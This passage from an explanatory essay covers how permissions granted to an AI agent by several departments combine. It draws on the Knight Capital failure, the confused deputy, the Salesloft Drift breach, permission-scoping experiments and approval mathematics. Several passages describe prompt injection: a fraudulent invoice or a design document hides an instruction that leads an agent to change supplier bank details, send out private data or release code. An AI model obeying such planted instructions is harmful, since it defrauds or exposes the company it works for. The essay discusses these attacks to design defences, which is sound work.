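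In July 2012 Knight added new code to SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused the on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg, which Knight meant to delete at the same time. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the update, and no second technician checked the installation. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing software, but the group in charge of SMARS did not.

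From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30, so anyone who read one of the first emails would have had almost an hour and a half to look for the fault or keep SMARS switched off.

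The eighth server handled 212 customer orders that Knight had received before the market opened and meant to enter in the opening auction. It kept sending out new trades for each one. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the orders were complete, but this information did not reach SMARS. Knight made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

Knight had limits that might have contained the damage. The account where the unexplained trades piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop new orders. Senior staff watched positions grow on a risk monitor that raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. They could not quickly tell where the trades came from. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team looked for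 the error while SMARS kept trading. During the search, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others. Exiting these positions cost more than $460 million and nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC concluded that Knight had broken the rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access, which it was enforcing for the first time, according to its press release (2013).

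Knight's trading failure is the closest precedent for an AI agent that acts quickly. An agent can choose its own steps, which SMARS could not, so its errors may be more varied and harder to recognise. But it needs the same protection that Knight lacked, a limit that the system enforces automatically. If the manufacturer's agent may pay out at most €50,000 a day, the payment system has to refuse any payment that would exceed that total. A clerk who watches the payments and has to remember the limit will probably be too late to stop an excess payment.

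### The three cases and the four gaps

All three organisations had more than one of the gaps that research on divided work points to.

| Gap | General Motors | Robodebt | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is responsible | No identifiable person had to decide on a fix | No one made sure that the system DHS built met DSS's condition | No one had to check the installation or read the emails |
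| Each relies on the other | Not clear from the findings | DSS relied on DHS's word, and ministers on both departments | The chief executive relied on eight senior employees, who relied on incomplete reviews |
| The person responsible lacks information | Engineers judging the fixes did not know about the airbags | The Cabinet committee did not know about averaging | Staff at the risk monitor could not see the limits or the source of the trades |
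| The person who knows lacks power | Not clear from the findings | Tribunal members could cancel a debt but not the scheme | The risk monitor could not stop orders |

Joint meetings are often proposed as a way to get information between departments, but they failed to do this at GM and in Robodebt. GM had a standing committee for that purpose, but nobody asked the specialists about safety. DSS and DHS officials met to discuss averaging the day after DSS stated its condition, and DSS asked the right question but got a false answer. DSS could have protected itself by looking at how DHS handled a few real cases in the 2015 pilot, when staff were already applying averaging by hand to people who did not reply.

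Mutual reliance is most visible among ministers. In the weeks before the budget, the Cabinet committee met constantly, for four to six hours at a time, and its members worked mainly from summaries by the finance department. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that ministers could not re-examine each proposal and had to trust the officials who had signed it. That is a fair defence of a busy minister, but it means 51 approvals involved much less scrutiny than you would expect from the number.

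Knight's reviews had a similar weakness, although compliance, business and technology staff all took part. Staff mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. They disagreed on whether some review procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, believing that the certification covered the controls themselves.

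### Cost pressure, bad faith and incompetence

Investigators who know a disaster happened can find a silo in almost any organisation, and these inquiries did not compare GM, the Australian departments or Knight with similar organisations that avoided trouble. Simpler explanations might therefore account for the failures just as well.

GM's engineers debated whether the fixes were worth the money. Yet the company's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the inquiry had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. Valukas reconciles the two by arguing that the engineers weighed the cost only because they had not understood that the defect was dangerous.

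The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, rejects that account as damage control in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*. GM had lost a court case which established that losing power on the road is a safety defect, and stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls. The group also objects that Valukas interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the weaker part. New Economic Perspectives' *How Institutional Defects Get Ignored* (2014) questions his independence because his law firm had long worked for GM and one of the firm's lawyers was GM's general counsel from 2006 to 2009.

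If these critics are right, "customer convenience" was an excuse and silos explain much less. But the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* describes how the US road safety regulator also missed the connection between the switch and the airbags, even after a report it had commissioned explained it. The regulator had no commercial reason to overlook the connection, so its failure makes it easier to believe that GM's engineers did not know about the airbags. It does not excuse the company for treating stalling as harmless, because GM's own history in court should have shown it otherwise.

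Bad faith explains more of Robodebt than of the other two cases. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed averaging had been removed, since the revised proposal still included 866,857 reviews and savings of A$1.1 billion, compared with A$1.2 billion before. The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found serious corrupt conduct by two and cleared the other four, including Morrison. It found that Withnell had deceived DSS in 2015, and that in 2017 Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It did not refer either for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence.

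The two inquiries therefore disagree about whether DSS was deceived in 2015 or went along with the deception. One reason to prefer the later inquiry's answer is that it questioned the participants specifically about the decisive meeting. However, they were recalling events from ten years earlier, and the inquiry did not regard Withnell as a frank witness. In either case, the division between the departments made the deception easier, because DSS depended on DHS to describe a system that DHS was designing.

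Pressure also played a part. The government wanted savings, the timetable was unrealistic, and Withnell's superior demanded results so harshly that few of her staff would bring her bad news. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought she had most likely worn Withnell down rather than told him to lie. Sharing legal advice would not have removed that pressure, but it would have made the lie much harder to sustain.

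All three failures involved individual incompetence. The DHS branch behind Robodebt was profoundly ignorant of social security law, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, but DHS had a legal division that could have made up for this. One GM engineer approved a bad switch and then obscured the change, but other GM engineers could have taken the switches apart years before an outsider did. At Knight, the original mistake was an ordinary slip that the SEC thought a simple written double-check could have caught.

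The SEC named no individual at Knight and found no sign of bad faith. It described the faulty wording of the chief executive's certificate as unintentional. This is partly because its task was to decide whether the firm's controls met a rule, just as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's was to decide whether particular people were corrupt. Still, Knight had been warned in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake.

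## How permissions from several departments combine in one agent

A company can instruct an AI agent not to access bank details, but the agent's language model may misread or ignore the instruction. Permissions are a firmer limit, because the software that holds the records blocks any action the agent lacks permission to take. But each department grants permissions only for its own systems, and the combined permissions may let the agent do something that no department would have approved.

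### Roles, least privilege and separation of duties

Companies usually manage permissions through role-based access control. An administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "accounts clerk", and assigns people to that role. New clerks get the role's permissions on their first day and lose them when they move to another job.

Under the principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s, nobody should have more access than their work requires. Assigning access by role only approximates this. A clerk who issues refunds twice a year can issue them all year, because no administrator has time to adjust access for every task. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) regards this as a compromise that companies had to accept for people. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so software could adjust the agent's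 access for each task.

Separation of duties also limits which roles can be combined. A company can declare two roles mutually exclusive, and its access software then prevents one person from holding both. The manufacturer in the invoice example could bar anyone who maintains supplier records from paying suppliers. But the software can enforce this only if it manages both roles. If procurement gives the agent access to the supplier database and finance gives it access to the payment system, each system contains only one of the roles, so neither detects a conflict. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function*, a guide from the consultancy Uniqus, gives a similar example from customer billing, where a single system identity that can propose, justify and post a credit combines duties that a company should keep separate.

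### The union of three departments' permissions

Suppose procurement gives the agent a set P of 15 permissions, finance a set F of 15 and legal a set L of 10. The agent then holds every permission that at least one department has granted, which is the union P ∪ F ∪ L. The sets do not overlap, so the agent has 40 permissions.

The agent can handle almost any invoice without waiting for anyone, and each department can truthfully report that it reviewed every permission it gave. But nobody has reviewed how the permissions work together, and forty permissions form 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2).

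| The two permissions come from | Number of pairs | Department that reviews both |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 15 × 14 ÷ 2 = 105 | Procurement |
| Finance | 15 × 14 ÷ 2 = 105 | Finance |
| Legal | 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 | Legal |
| Procurement and finance | 15 × 15 = 225 | None |
| Procurement and legal | 15 × 10 = 150 | None |
| Finance and legal | 15 × 10 = 150 | None |

Of the 780 pairs of permissions, 525 (67%) join two departments, so no single department reviews them. Most are harmless, such as reading a contract and looking up a supplier's phone number. But one pair lets the agent edit a supplier's bank details and pay that supplier. Procurement properly approved the first permission and finance properly approved the second, yet an agent that holds both breaks separation of duties. If the forklift invoice is fraudulent, this pair costs the company €18,400.

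At a minute each, someone could review all 525 pairs in under nine hours, which is feasible. Larger combinations take longer. Forty permissions form 9,880 sets of three, and reviewing the 8,850 that span at least two departments would take about 148 hours at the same rate.

Some dangers appear only when an agent has three permissions at once. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) draws on the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with outsiders. Someone who controls the untrusted content can then hide an instruction in it that tells the agent to send the private data out. An agent that reads contracts, receives invoices from strangers and emails suppliers has all three permissions.

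### The Salesloft Drift breach

Broad permissions are also a risk when an agent does nothing wrong, because someone may steal them. In August 2025, thieves used the connections of Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the software firm Salesloft, to copy customer records from many companies. Companies typically connect Drift to other systems to track their dealings with customers, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. These connections relied on access tokens, which are stored digital keys that let one program into another.

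Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, reports that it had put the Drift chatbot on its website so that visitors could get in touch. The chatbot was linked to Salesforce, which Cloudflare uses to keep track of customers and handle their support requests. Through this link, the thieves reached Salesforce "cases", which Cloudflare says can contain customers' exchanges with support and comments that sales and support staff write to one another.

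Cloudflare was one of many victims. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the breach (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), gives the dates of the thefts as 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token. The thieves had also used Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, though they could reach only accounts linked to Drift. The Record reported that most of the data taken from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, was business contacts, internal sales accounts and basic case records, but that a limited number of its customers may have had more sensitive data exposed.

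Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the thieves had taken the tokens from Drift's own systems, which meant they could use the chatbot's access without going through the chatbot. That access spanned sales and support because both teams worked in one Salesforce system. A manager who approves a chat tool for website visitors will probably think about sales leads, and the support team has no obvious reason to be involved. Narrower permissions would not have prevented the theft, but they would have made the tokens much less useful.

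### The confused deputy

An agent can also misuse a permission on behalf of someone who does not have it. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy, a name that comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing information because it had permission to change that file, even though the customer did not.

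Hardy concluded that the compiler failed because it had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. It should have used its own authority for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output. The code was correct when written and became wrong only when Tymshare added the extra permission. Tymshare then gave the compiler a command for choosing between its two authorities, but other programs soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file eventually contained 14 "ands" and "ors". Each time the company allowed something new, it made some previously safe program unsafe, and each new restriction broke a legitimate program.

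The payments agent has authority from three departments and also reads text from strangers. Whoever sent the forklift invoice has no right to change the supplier's record, but the agent does, and it changed the record because of what the invoice contained.

Hardy preferred a design based on capabilities. A capability identifies one object and carries the right to use it. Tymshare's customers would have passed the compiler a capability for their own output file, and could not have passed one for the billing file because they had none. In the invoice example, procurement could give the agent a capability for one supplier's bank details after someone has phoned that supplier. This works only if the agent does not already hold capabilities for every supplier. If it does, a language model decides which to use after reading the invoice, and a fraudulent invoice can mislead the model. Rajani, Garg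 and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* later proved that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control and gave the first formal definition, for programs, of freedom from confused deputy attacks.

### The intersection of agent, user and task

A company can instead limit the agent to the permissions common to three sets, A ∩ U ∩ T, where A contains the permissions the company has given the agent, U those of the person who requested the work, and T those that the task needs. Intersecting the three departments' sets would leave the agent with no permissions, because those sets share nothing.

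Suppose a finance clerk asks the agent to check and pay the forklift invoice. A has 40 permissions. The clerk has 15 in finance and may also view supplier records and read contracts, so U has 17. The task needs five, which make up T: read the invoice, check that a clerk has approved it, pay it, view the supplier's record and read the contract. All five are in both A and U, so the agent gets only those five. They form ten pairs, seven of which join two departments, and a reviewer could check them in a few minutes. The right to edit bank details is in A but not in U or T, so when the agent finds the new account number, it has to stop and refer the question to procurement.

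This restriction causes delays. If the forklift firm really has changed banks, its bill waits until someone in procurement has time. The company also wanted an agent that works across departments, and an agent with one employee's permissions often can't do that. A senior manager with wide access could request the whole job, but then U barely limits the agent. Noyan points out that an attacker can wait for a task from such a user. If invoices arrive overnight and nobody requests the work, there is no U. For agents that work on their own, Noyan suggests a fixed maximum set of permissions, which cloud providers already allow for other automated services.

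### Predicting what a task needs

T is the hardest of these sets to know in advance. Noyan's design, task-based permission scoping, estimates it with a classifier, a model that reads the request and predicts which permissions it requires. The classifier is separate from the agent, so a compromised agent cannot persuade it to grant more permissions. Two fixed rules limit the prediction. It cannot exceed the department's ceiling, and the system checks what remains against a list of forbidden combinations and removes one permission from any dangerous pair. If an engineer asks for a summary of a page in the company's knowledge base, the agent receives only the right to read the knowledge base, even though the engineering ceiling allows twelve other tools.

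Noyan had a language model write 600 work requests for a fictional software company with six departments. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the permissions it needed from a set of 15. A human expert independently labelled 60 of the requests and disagreed with the model on 20. On review, the expert attributed eight disagreements to errors by the model and ten to their own errors, and could not decide on two. Even an expert often gets the minimum set of permissions wrong. The exercise also uncovered mistakes in the fictional company's policy. In 46 cases, a plausible request needed a permission outside its department's ceiling. Revising the policy and ceilings reduced this to three.

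In the follow-up experiment, Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. Training took about 14 minutes. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model given six examples.

| Result on 100 test requests | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that received an unnecessary permission | 23% | 42% |
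| Requests that lacked a necessary permission | 21% | 11% |
| Granted permissions that were necessary (average) | 90% | 84% |

Before the experiment, Noyan had required for real use that fewer than 10% of requests lack a necessary permission and that at least 90% of granted permissions be necessary. No setting of either model met both conditions. At Claude Haiku's most permissive setting, 10% of requests lacked a necessary permission, and only 70% of granted permissions were necessary. At RoBERTa-large's strictest setting, 94% of granted permissions were necessary, but 27% of requests lacked one they needed.

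Noyan measured the security gain by weighting each permission by risk and comparing the system with an agent that always holds all 15. Department ceilings alone removed 28% of the weighted total, and adding the classifier raised this to 84%. Few companies give every agent every permission, so the ceilings are a fairer baseline, and the classifier removed 78% of the weighted total that remained under them. But the measure also counts permissions that the system wrongly removes, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. With both in place, 23% of requests lacked at least one permission they needed, and the task would fail unless an employee granted what was missing.

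The rules against forbidden combinations had no effect while the classifier was working, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then tested the rules without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it. They reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 12% to 14%, and blocked 6% of legitimate requests in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data and analytics. The other three departments' ceilings contained no forbidden pair. Because the rules acted on what a department might do rather than on what the request involved, 56 of the 57 blocked requests would never have used both permissions in the pair.

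It would therefore be better to apply such a rule while the agent is working. The agent could edit a supplier's bank details or pay the supplier, but once it had done one, the software would block the other. Noyan recommends this method but has not tested it. For payments, the rule would also have to take earlier tasks into account. Otherwise the agent could change the account in one task on Monday and pay the invoice in another on Tuesday. The block should stay on the supplier's record until someone else has confirmed the new details.

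All these results rest on synthetic data in which each request came from a single department, so they are weak evidence about an agent that works for three. The classifier reads only the opening request, so its decision cannot account for what the agent discovers later. An agent investigating a software fault may find that it has to run code, and would have to stop and ask for permission. In the invoice example this would be an advantage, because the request to pay a bill does not mention a new bank account and the agent would start without permission to change one.

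### Narrowing authority and checking it again

When an agent delegates part of its task to another agent, it should pass on only the permissions needed for that part, so that authority shrinks with each delegation. Computer scientists call this attenuation. If the payments agent asks a second agent to read the forklift contract, the second agent needs permission to read that document and none of the other 39 permissions. The system should also check the permission when the second agent uses it, because circumstances may have changed since it was granted.

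Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, put both ideas into a framework for what they call compositional authorisation. It adds rules for agents to a company's existing access rules without changing people's rights. An agent may open a folder only if a chain of delegations leads back to a person who may open it, and only while the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the folder belongs to. A delegation can carry conditions, such as an expiry time or use only on the company network. Software in front of each system intercepts every action and checks these requirements against current records. The expiry or withdrawal of a delegation therefore takes effect at the next request, whereas the contents of the access tokens that most agents use today are fixed once issued.

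In one example, a developer named Alice delegates to a planning agent, which gives one agent permission to read a design document and another permission to change code. The document contains a hidden instruction to release the code. The reading agent may try to follow it, but its own attempt will fail because it has no access to the code. This protection depends on every action passing through the checking software.

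Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent can obtain a permission only if some person has that permission and has delegated it through a valid chain. The proof covers one permission at a time. If the head of procurement delegates the editing of bank details and the head of finance delegates payments, both chains are valid, but the agent still holds a dangerous combination of permissions. The company could close this gap by adding a condition to the payment delegation, for example that nobody has changed the supplier's bank details in the past three days.

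The framework usually checks permissions quickly. Ibrahim and Li tested it on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships between people, agents and files. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every test. In the largest test, a few slow checks made the average 2.2 times as long as it was without the agent rules. They measured speed and memory, but not how many legitimate tasks the rules would block.

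Attenuation also does little to limit influence in the other direction. Alice's reading agent cannot release code, but it can return a misleading summary to the planning agent, which can then ask the coding agent to release code.

### Finding dangerous combinations

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes reviewing how agents can influence one another before they are deployed. A least-privilege review covers what one agent may access, while a least-autonomy review also covers what other agents may do if the first agent can influence them. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats messages as influence in both directions because a reply can carry a harmful instruction just as a request can.

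The method starts with a tree of the company's departments and records. The distance between two actions is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both records, counting the whole company as 0, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. If procurement, finance and legal sit directly below the top of the manufacturer's tree, two actions in different departments have D = 0 and a distance between 0.5 and 1. Two actions in the same department have D of at least 1 and a distance of at most 0.25. Every one of the 525 cross-department pairs therefore scores at least twice as high as any of the other 255.

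A system then has to pass three tests. First, no agent may be able to take, directly or through other agents, two actions that are further apart than a limit the company sets. Second, the company must have explicitly allowed every significant line of influence between agents. Third, agents must not be able to combine in certain harmful ways, such as when an agent that approves access can influence, or be influenced by, an agent that needs the approval.

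The distance limit is too coarse for the payments agent. A limit of 0.4 would forbid all 525 pairs, including the harmless ones. The distance also depends only on which records the agent uses, so reading a supplier's bank details and then paying the supplier gets the same score as changing those details and then paying. To catch the dangerous pair, someone who understands both departments has to list which approvals unlock which actions and which areas must stay apart. The formula can help that person decide where to look. Parisel demonstrates the calculation on an invented company with ten agents but has not measured how many real problems it would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

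### One agent for each department

The manufacturer could avoid combining permissions in one agent by giving each department its own. The finance agent would then have to ask the procurement agent to change a bank account. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, tested how well agents handle this arrangement by simulating an organisation with 11 agents in six departments, each agent restricted to its own tools. They gave the agents 300 tasks, most of which required cooperation.

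The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks, and most of the 12 models completed fewer than half. Individual agents did much better on their own parts of the tasks, where strong models often succeeded more than 80% of the time. On operational tasks with several stages, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 78% of the stages but only half of the tasks. Agents often failed to involve a colleague or left out information that the next agent needed. Sometimes an agent that could not find a record created a new one. In a supplier database, that could leave two entries for the forklift firm with different bank accounts.

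The tasks were synthetic, and the models date from May 2026 or earlier, so current models may do better. Yu and colleagues compared different models but did not test a single agent with all the tools. Their results therefore show that restricted agents have difficulty cooperating, but not how much of the failure comes from the restrictions.

Permissions from several departments can cause harm in combination even when each department has its own agent. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company with separate agents for sales, accounting, staff pay and purchasing. Each agent worked in its own system and passed every access review. When the sales agent closed a deal, the accounting agent recorded the revenue, the purchasing agent bought outside services and the pay agent raised the salesperson's commission.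 Nobody compared the commission with what the deal earned after the cost of those services. In 87 cases over nine months, the company paid more in commission than it made on the deal.

Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which advises companies on such controls. They do not name the company, and the case may be an illustration rather than a real event. It is still plausible, because it requires no fraud or faulty agent. They recommend assessing separation of duties across the whole chain of actions and giving each transaction an identifier that all the systems share. An automatic check could then have compared commission and margin before the company paid.

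## What adding approvers does to errors and delay

When no department reviews how an agent's permissions combine, the obvious remedy is joint authorisation, in which several departments must agree before the agent may act. The manufacturer could keep its payments agent switched off until procurement, finance and legal had all approved it. Each extra approver is another chance to catch a dangerous agent, but may also reject a useful one, and the company has to wait for every answer. The result depends partly on how many approvals the company requires, but more on whether the approvers judge independently and whether any of them looks at the whole agent.

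### How individual errors add up

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz built the standard model of this problem in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984). They assume that everyone who judges proposals makes mistakes, and that the structure of an organisation determines how those mistakes combine. They compare hierarchies, where a proposal goes ahead only if every level approves it, with polyarchies, where it goes ahead as soon as any one unit accepts it. In a polyarchy, for example, an inventor turned down by one firm can find another that likes the idea. Hierarchies reject more good proposals than polyarchies do, but they also accept fewer bad ones.

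Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, add the committee, in which every member judges every proposal and a minimum number must agree. Suppose there are n reviewers and at least k of them must approve. Each reviewer approves a good proposal with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂. If the reviewers judge independently, the probability that the organisation approves a proposal is

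h = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

where p is p₁ or p₂, depending on the proposal, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers from n. The formula becomes much simpler at the extremes. If all n reviewers must approve, h = p^n. If one approval is enough, h = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose reviewers from procurement, finance and legal each examine the whole payments agent. Each passes a good agent with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2.

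| Rule | Good agents approved | Bad agents approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 20% |
| All three must approve | 0.9³ = 72.9% | 0.2³ = 0.8% |
| Two of three must approve | 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2% | 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% |
| Any one may approve | 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% | 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% |

Requiring unanimous approval blocks almost every bad agent but also more than a quarter of the good ones. Requiring approval from two of three reviewers blocks more bad agents and fewer good ones than relying on a single reviewer.

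If a company requires unanimous approval, each additional approver helps less. A fourth would cut the share of bad agents approved from 0.8% to 0.16%, but would also cut the share of good agents approved from 72.9% to 65.6%. The company may not notice the second effect, because someone has to explain the loss when a bad agent gets through, but nobody finds out what a rejected agent would have saved.

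### Choosing a rule

The best rule depends on how common bad proposals are and how much harm they do. Let α be the share of proposals that are good, z₁ the gain from a good one and z₂ the loss from a bad one. Sah and Stiglitz combine these into one number,

β = (1 − α) × z₂ ÷ (α × z₁)

which is the loss at stake in the bad proposals divided by the gain at stake in the good ones. The higher β is, the more approvals the organisation should require.

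For the three reviewers above, the best rule under their formula is to require one approval if β is between 0.002 and 0.07, two if it is between 0.07 and 2.5, and all three if it is between 2.5 and 91. Below 0.002 the company should approve every agent without a review, and above 91 it should approve none. If 80% of proposed agents are good, requiring all three approvals is best once a bad agent costs more than about ten times what a good one earns. A bad agent that pays suppliers might well cost that much, but one that only looks up phone numbers would not.

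The same calculation applies to a single action. Suppose promptly approving a genuine change of bank details is worth €50 and approving a fraudulent one costs €18,400. If one request in a thousand is fraudulent, β is about 0.4 and the company should require two approvals out of three. If one in a hundred is, β is about 3.7 and the company should require all three. The best rule can therefore change when fraud becomes more common, even if the agent and its reviewers stay the same.

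Companies tend to choose one of two extremes, "everyone signs" or "anyone can sign", because these rules are easy to write down. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the model, finds that organisations usually lose efficiency by using pure hierarchies or polyarchies.

Requiring more approvals does particular harm when reviewers are already strict. For two reviewers, with good and bad proposals equally common and equally important, Sah and Stiglitz show that requiring one approval is better than requiring two whenever each reviewer's pass rates for good and bad proposals, p₁ and p₂, add up to less than 1. Suppose two cautious reviewers each pass 60% of good agents and 5% of bad ones. If both must approve, 36% of good agents and 0.25% of bad ones get through. If either may approve, 84% of good agents and about 10% of bad ones do. Offices that can veto a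 project but get no credit for its success may be similarly cautious.

People also change what they propose when they know how others will judge it. Sah and Stiglitz expect inventors to produce the kinds of project most likely to pass. Project teams in the German agencies that Schmitz and colleagues studied cut back their plans before a review.

### Reviews in sequence and at the same time

A company that requires three approvals can ask for them one after another or all at once. If it asks one after another, the review ends at the first refusal, which saves work. With the reviewers above, a bad agent then needs 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 reviews on average, and a good one needs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Asking all at once always takes three reviews. The chance of approval is the same either way if the reviewers do not influence one another.

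Reviewing in sequence takes longer, though. If each review takes a week, an agent that passes all three waits three weeks, compared with one week if the departments work at the same time. Sah and Stiglitz assume that the loss from delay grows with the number of successive reviews. On that assumption, committees cause the least delay and hierarchies the most.

In practice a committee is slower than this suggests, because it has to wait for its slowest member. If each department has an 80% chance of finishing within a week, three departments all finish in time only 51% of the time, and six only 26%. Members also need time to discuss their findings. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if each member needs a fixed time to explain their findings, n members need n times as long in a joint meeting, but n × (n − 1) times as long if they talk in pairs. Three departments would therefore need three slots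 in a joint meeting or six in pairs, and six departments would need six or 30. A joint meeting saves more time as the number of approvers grows, but it also lets them hear one another's opinions before they decide.

### Approvers who follow one another

Unanimity passes only 0.8% of bad agents when the three reviewers judge independently, because they rarely all make the same mistake. If the second and third reviewers instead copy the first in half of all cases, unanimity passes 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4% of bad agents, 13 times as many. Adding more approvers could not bring the rate below 10%, because in half of all cases they would all copy the first reviewer, who passes 20% of bad agents.

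Approvers can copy each other's decisions without being lazy. A lawyer who knows that finance has approved a payments agent has some reason to think it is sound, since finance knows more about payments. But if finance approved it because legal would review it too, neither approval is much evidence that the agent is sound. The certificate that Knight Capital's chief executive signed was based on a similar chain of trust.

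Sah and Stiglitz prove that if each reviewer is right more often than wrong about both good and bad proposals, each does best to follow their own evidence, whatever the other reviewers do. The proof compares this only with voting against the evidence, so it does not cover reviewers who approve everything unread, which is the main worry in a busy company.

Reviewers could also become less careful even if they stay independent. When all three reviewers must approve an agent and each passes 58% of bad agents, they are barely better than one reviewer who passes 20%. So if a head of finance skims an agent as one of three approvers but would have studied it closely as the only one, the company may have tripled the work without becoming any safer.

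Sah and Stiglitz suggest why this might happen. The more important a decision is, the more people have to approve it, and the less each person's vote matters. They offer this as one explanation for why people in seemingly powerful jobs feel powerless. Having less influence may also lead people to put less effort into a review, and having more approvers makes it harder to say who answers for the result.

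### Approvers who each check only their own department

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, every reviewer judges the whole proposal. But in a company with silos, procurement would check what the agent does to supplier records, finance would check its payments, and legal would check which contracts it can open. Sah and Stiglitz did not consider this situation, so the figures that follow are an inference from the formula.

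Suppose the agent has a fault that only procurement can recognise, such as merging the records of suppliers with similar names. Procurement passes the agent with probability 0.2, but finance and legal find nothing wrong in their own areas, so each passes it with probability 0.9, as they would a good agent. If all three must approve, the agent gets through in 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 16.2% of cases. If two approvals are enough, it gets through in 84.6%, mainly because finance and legal can outvote procurement.

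The problem is worse when the harm comes from a combination of permissions. The agent can edit a supplier's bank details, which procurement considers normal, and pay suppliers, which finance considers normal. Each department sees only a part of the agent that is sound on its own, and approves it with probability 0.9.

| Type of agent | All three must approve | Two of three | Any one |
|---|---|---|---|
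| Good | 72.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Bad, and every reviewer can recognise it | 0.8% | 10.4% | 48.8% |
| Bad, but only one department can recognise it | 16.2% | 84.6% | 99.2% |
| Combination harm that no department can recognise | 72.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

The last row is identical to the first, so the three departments approve combination harms at the same rate as good agents. Their unanimous approval therefore doesn't help the company distinguish between them. Adding a fourth department that also checks only its own part lowers both approval rates to 65.6%, which the company could also achieve by rejecting one in ten agents at random.

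Changing what one approver examines has a much larger effect. If the finance reviewer examined the whole agent instead of only its payments, and recognised combination harms as reliably as other faults, three approvers would pass 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 16.2% of those harms and still pass 72.9% of good agents. Even if that reviewer missed half of the combination harms, the rate would still fall to 40.5%. Two-thirds of the pairs among the payments agent's 40 permissions join two departments, so the reviewer would have many combinations to examine.

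Each department also needs a veto over its own part of the action, because majority voting would let the others outvote the experts on that part. Two-of-three approval looked like the best compromise when every department judged the whole action.

The table exaggerates the difference between silos and a team that judges everything. Staff in silos know something about their neighbours' work, and an experienced finance reviewer would probably ask who can change the bank details. Putting specialists in one room is also not enough to make them consider the whole problem, as General Motors' committee of engineers showed.

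### Seventy clearances

An agent that works across departments may need far more than three approvals, including those for permissions, data protection, security and budgets. In *Implementation*, their 1973 book about a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky counted 70 clearances, or points where some participant had to agree. They calculated that if each clearance independently had a 99% chance of success, all 70 would succeed with probability 0.99^70, or about 49%, so even a programme with little opposition would be slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

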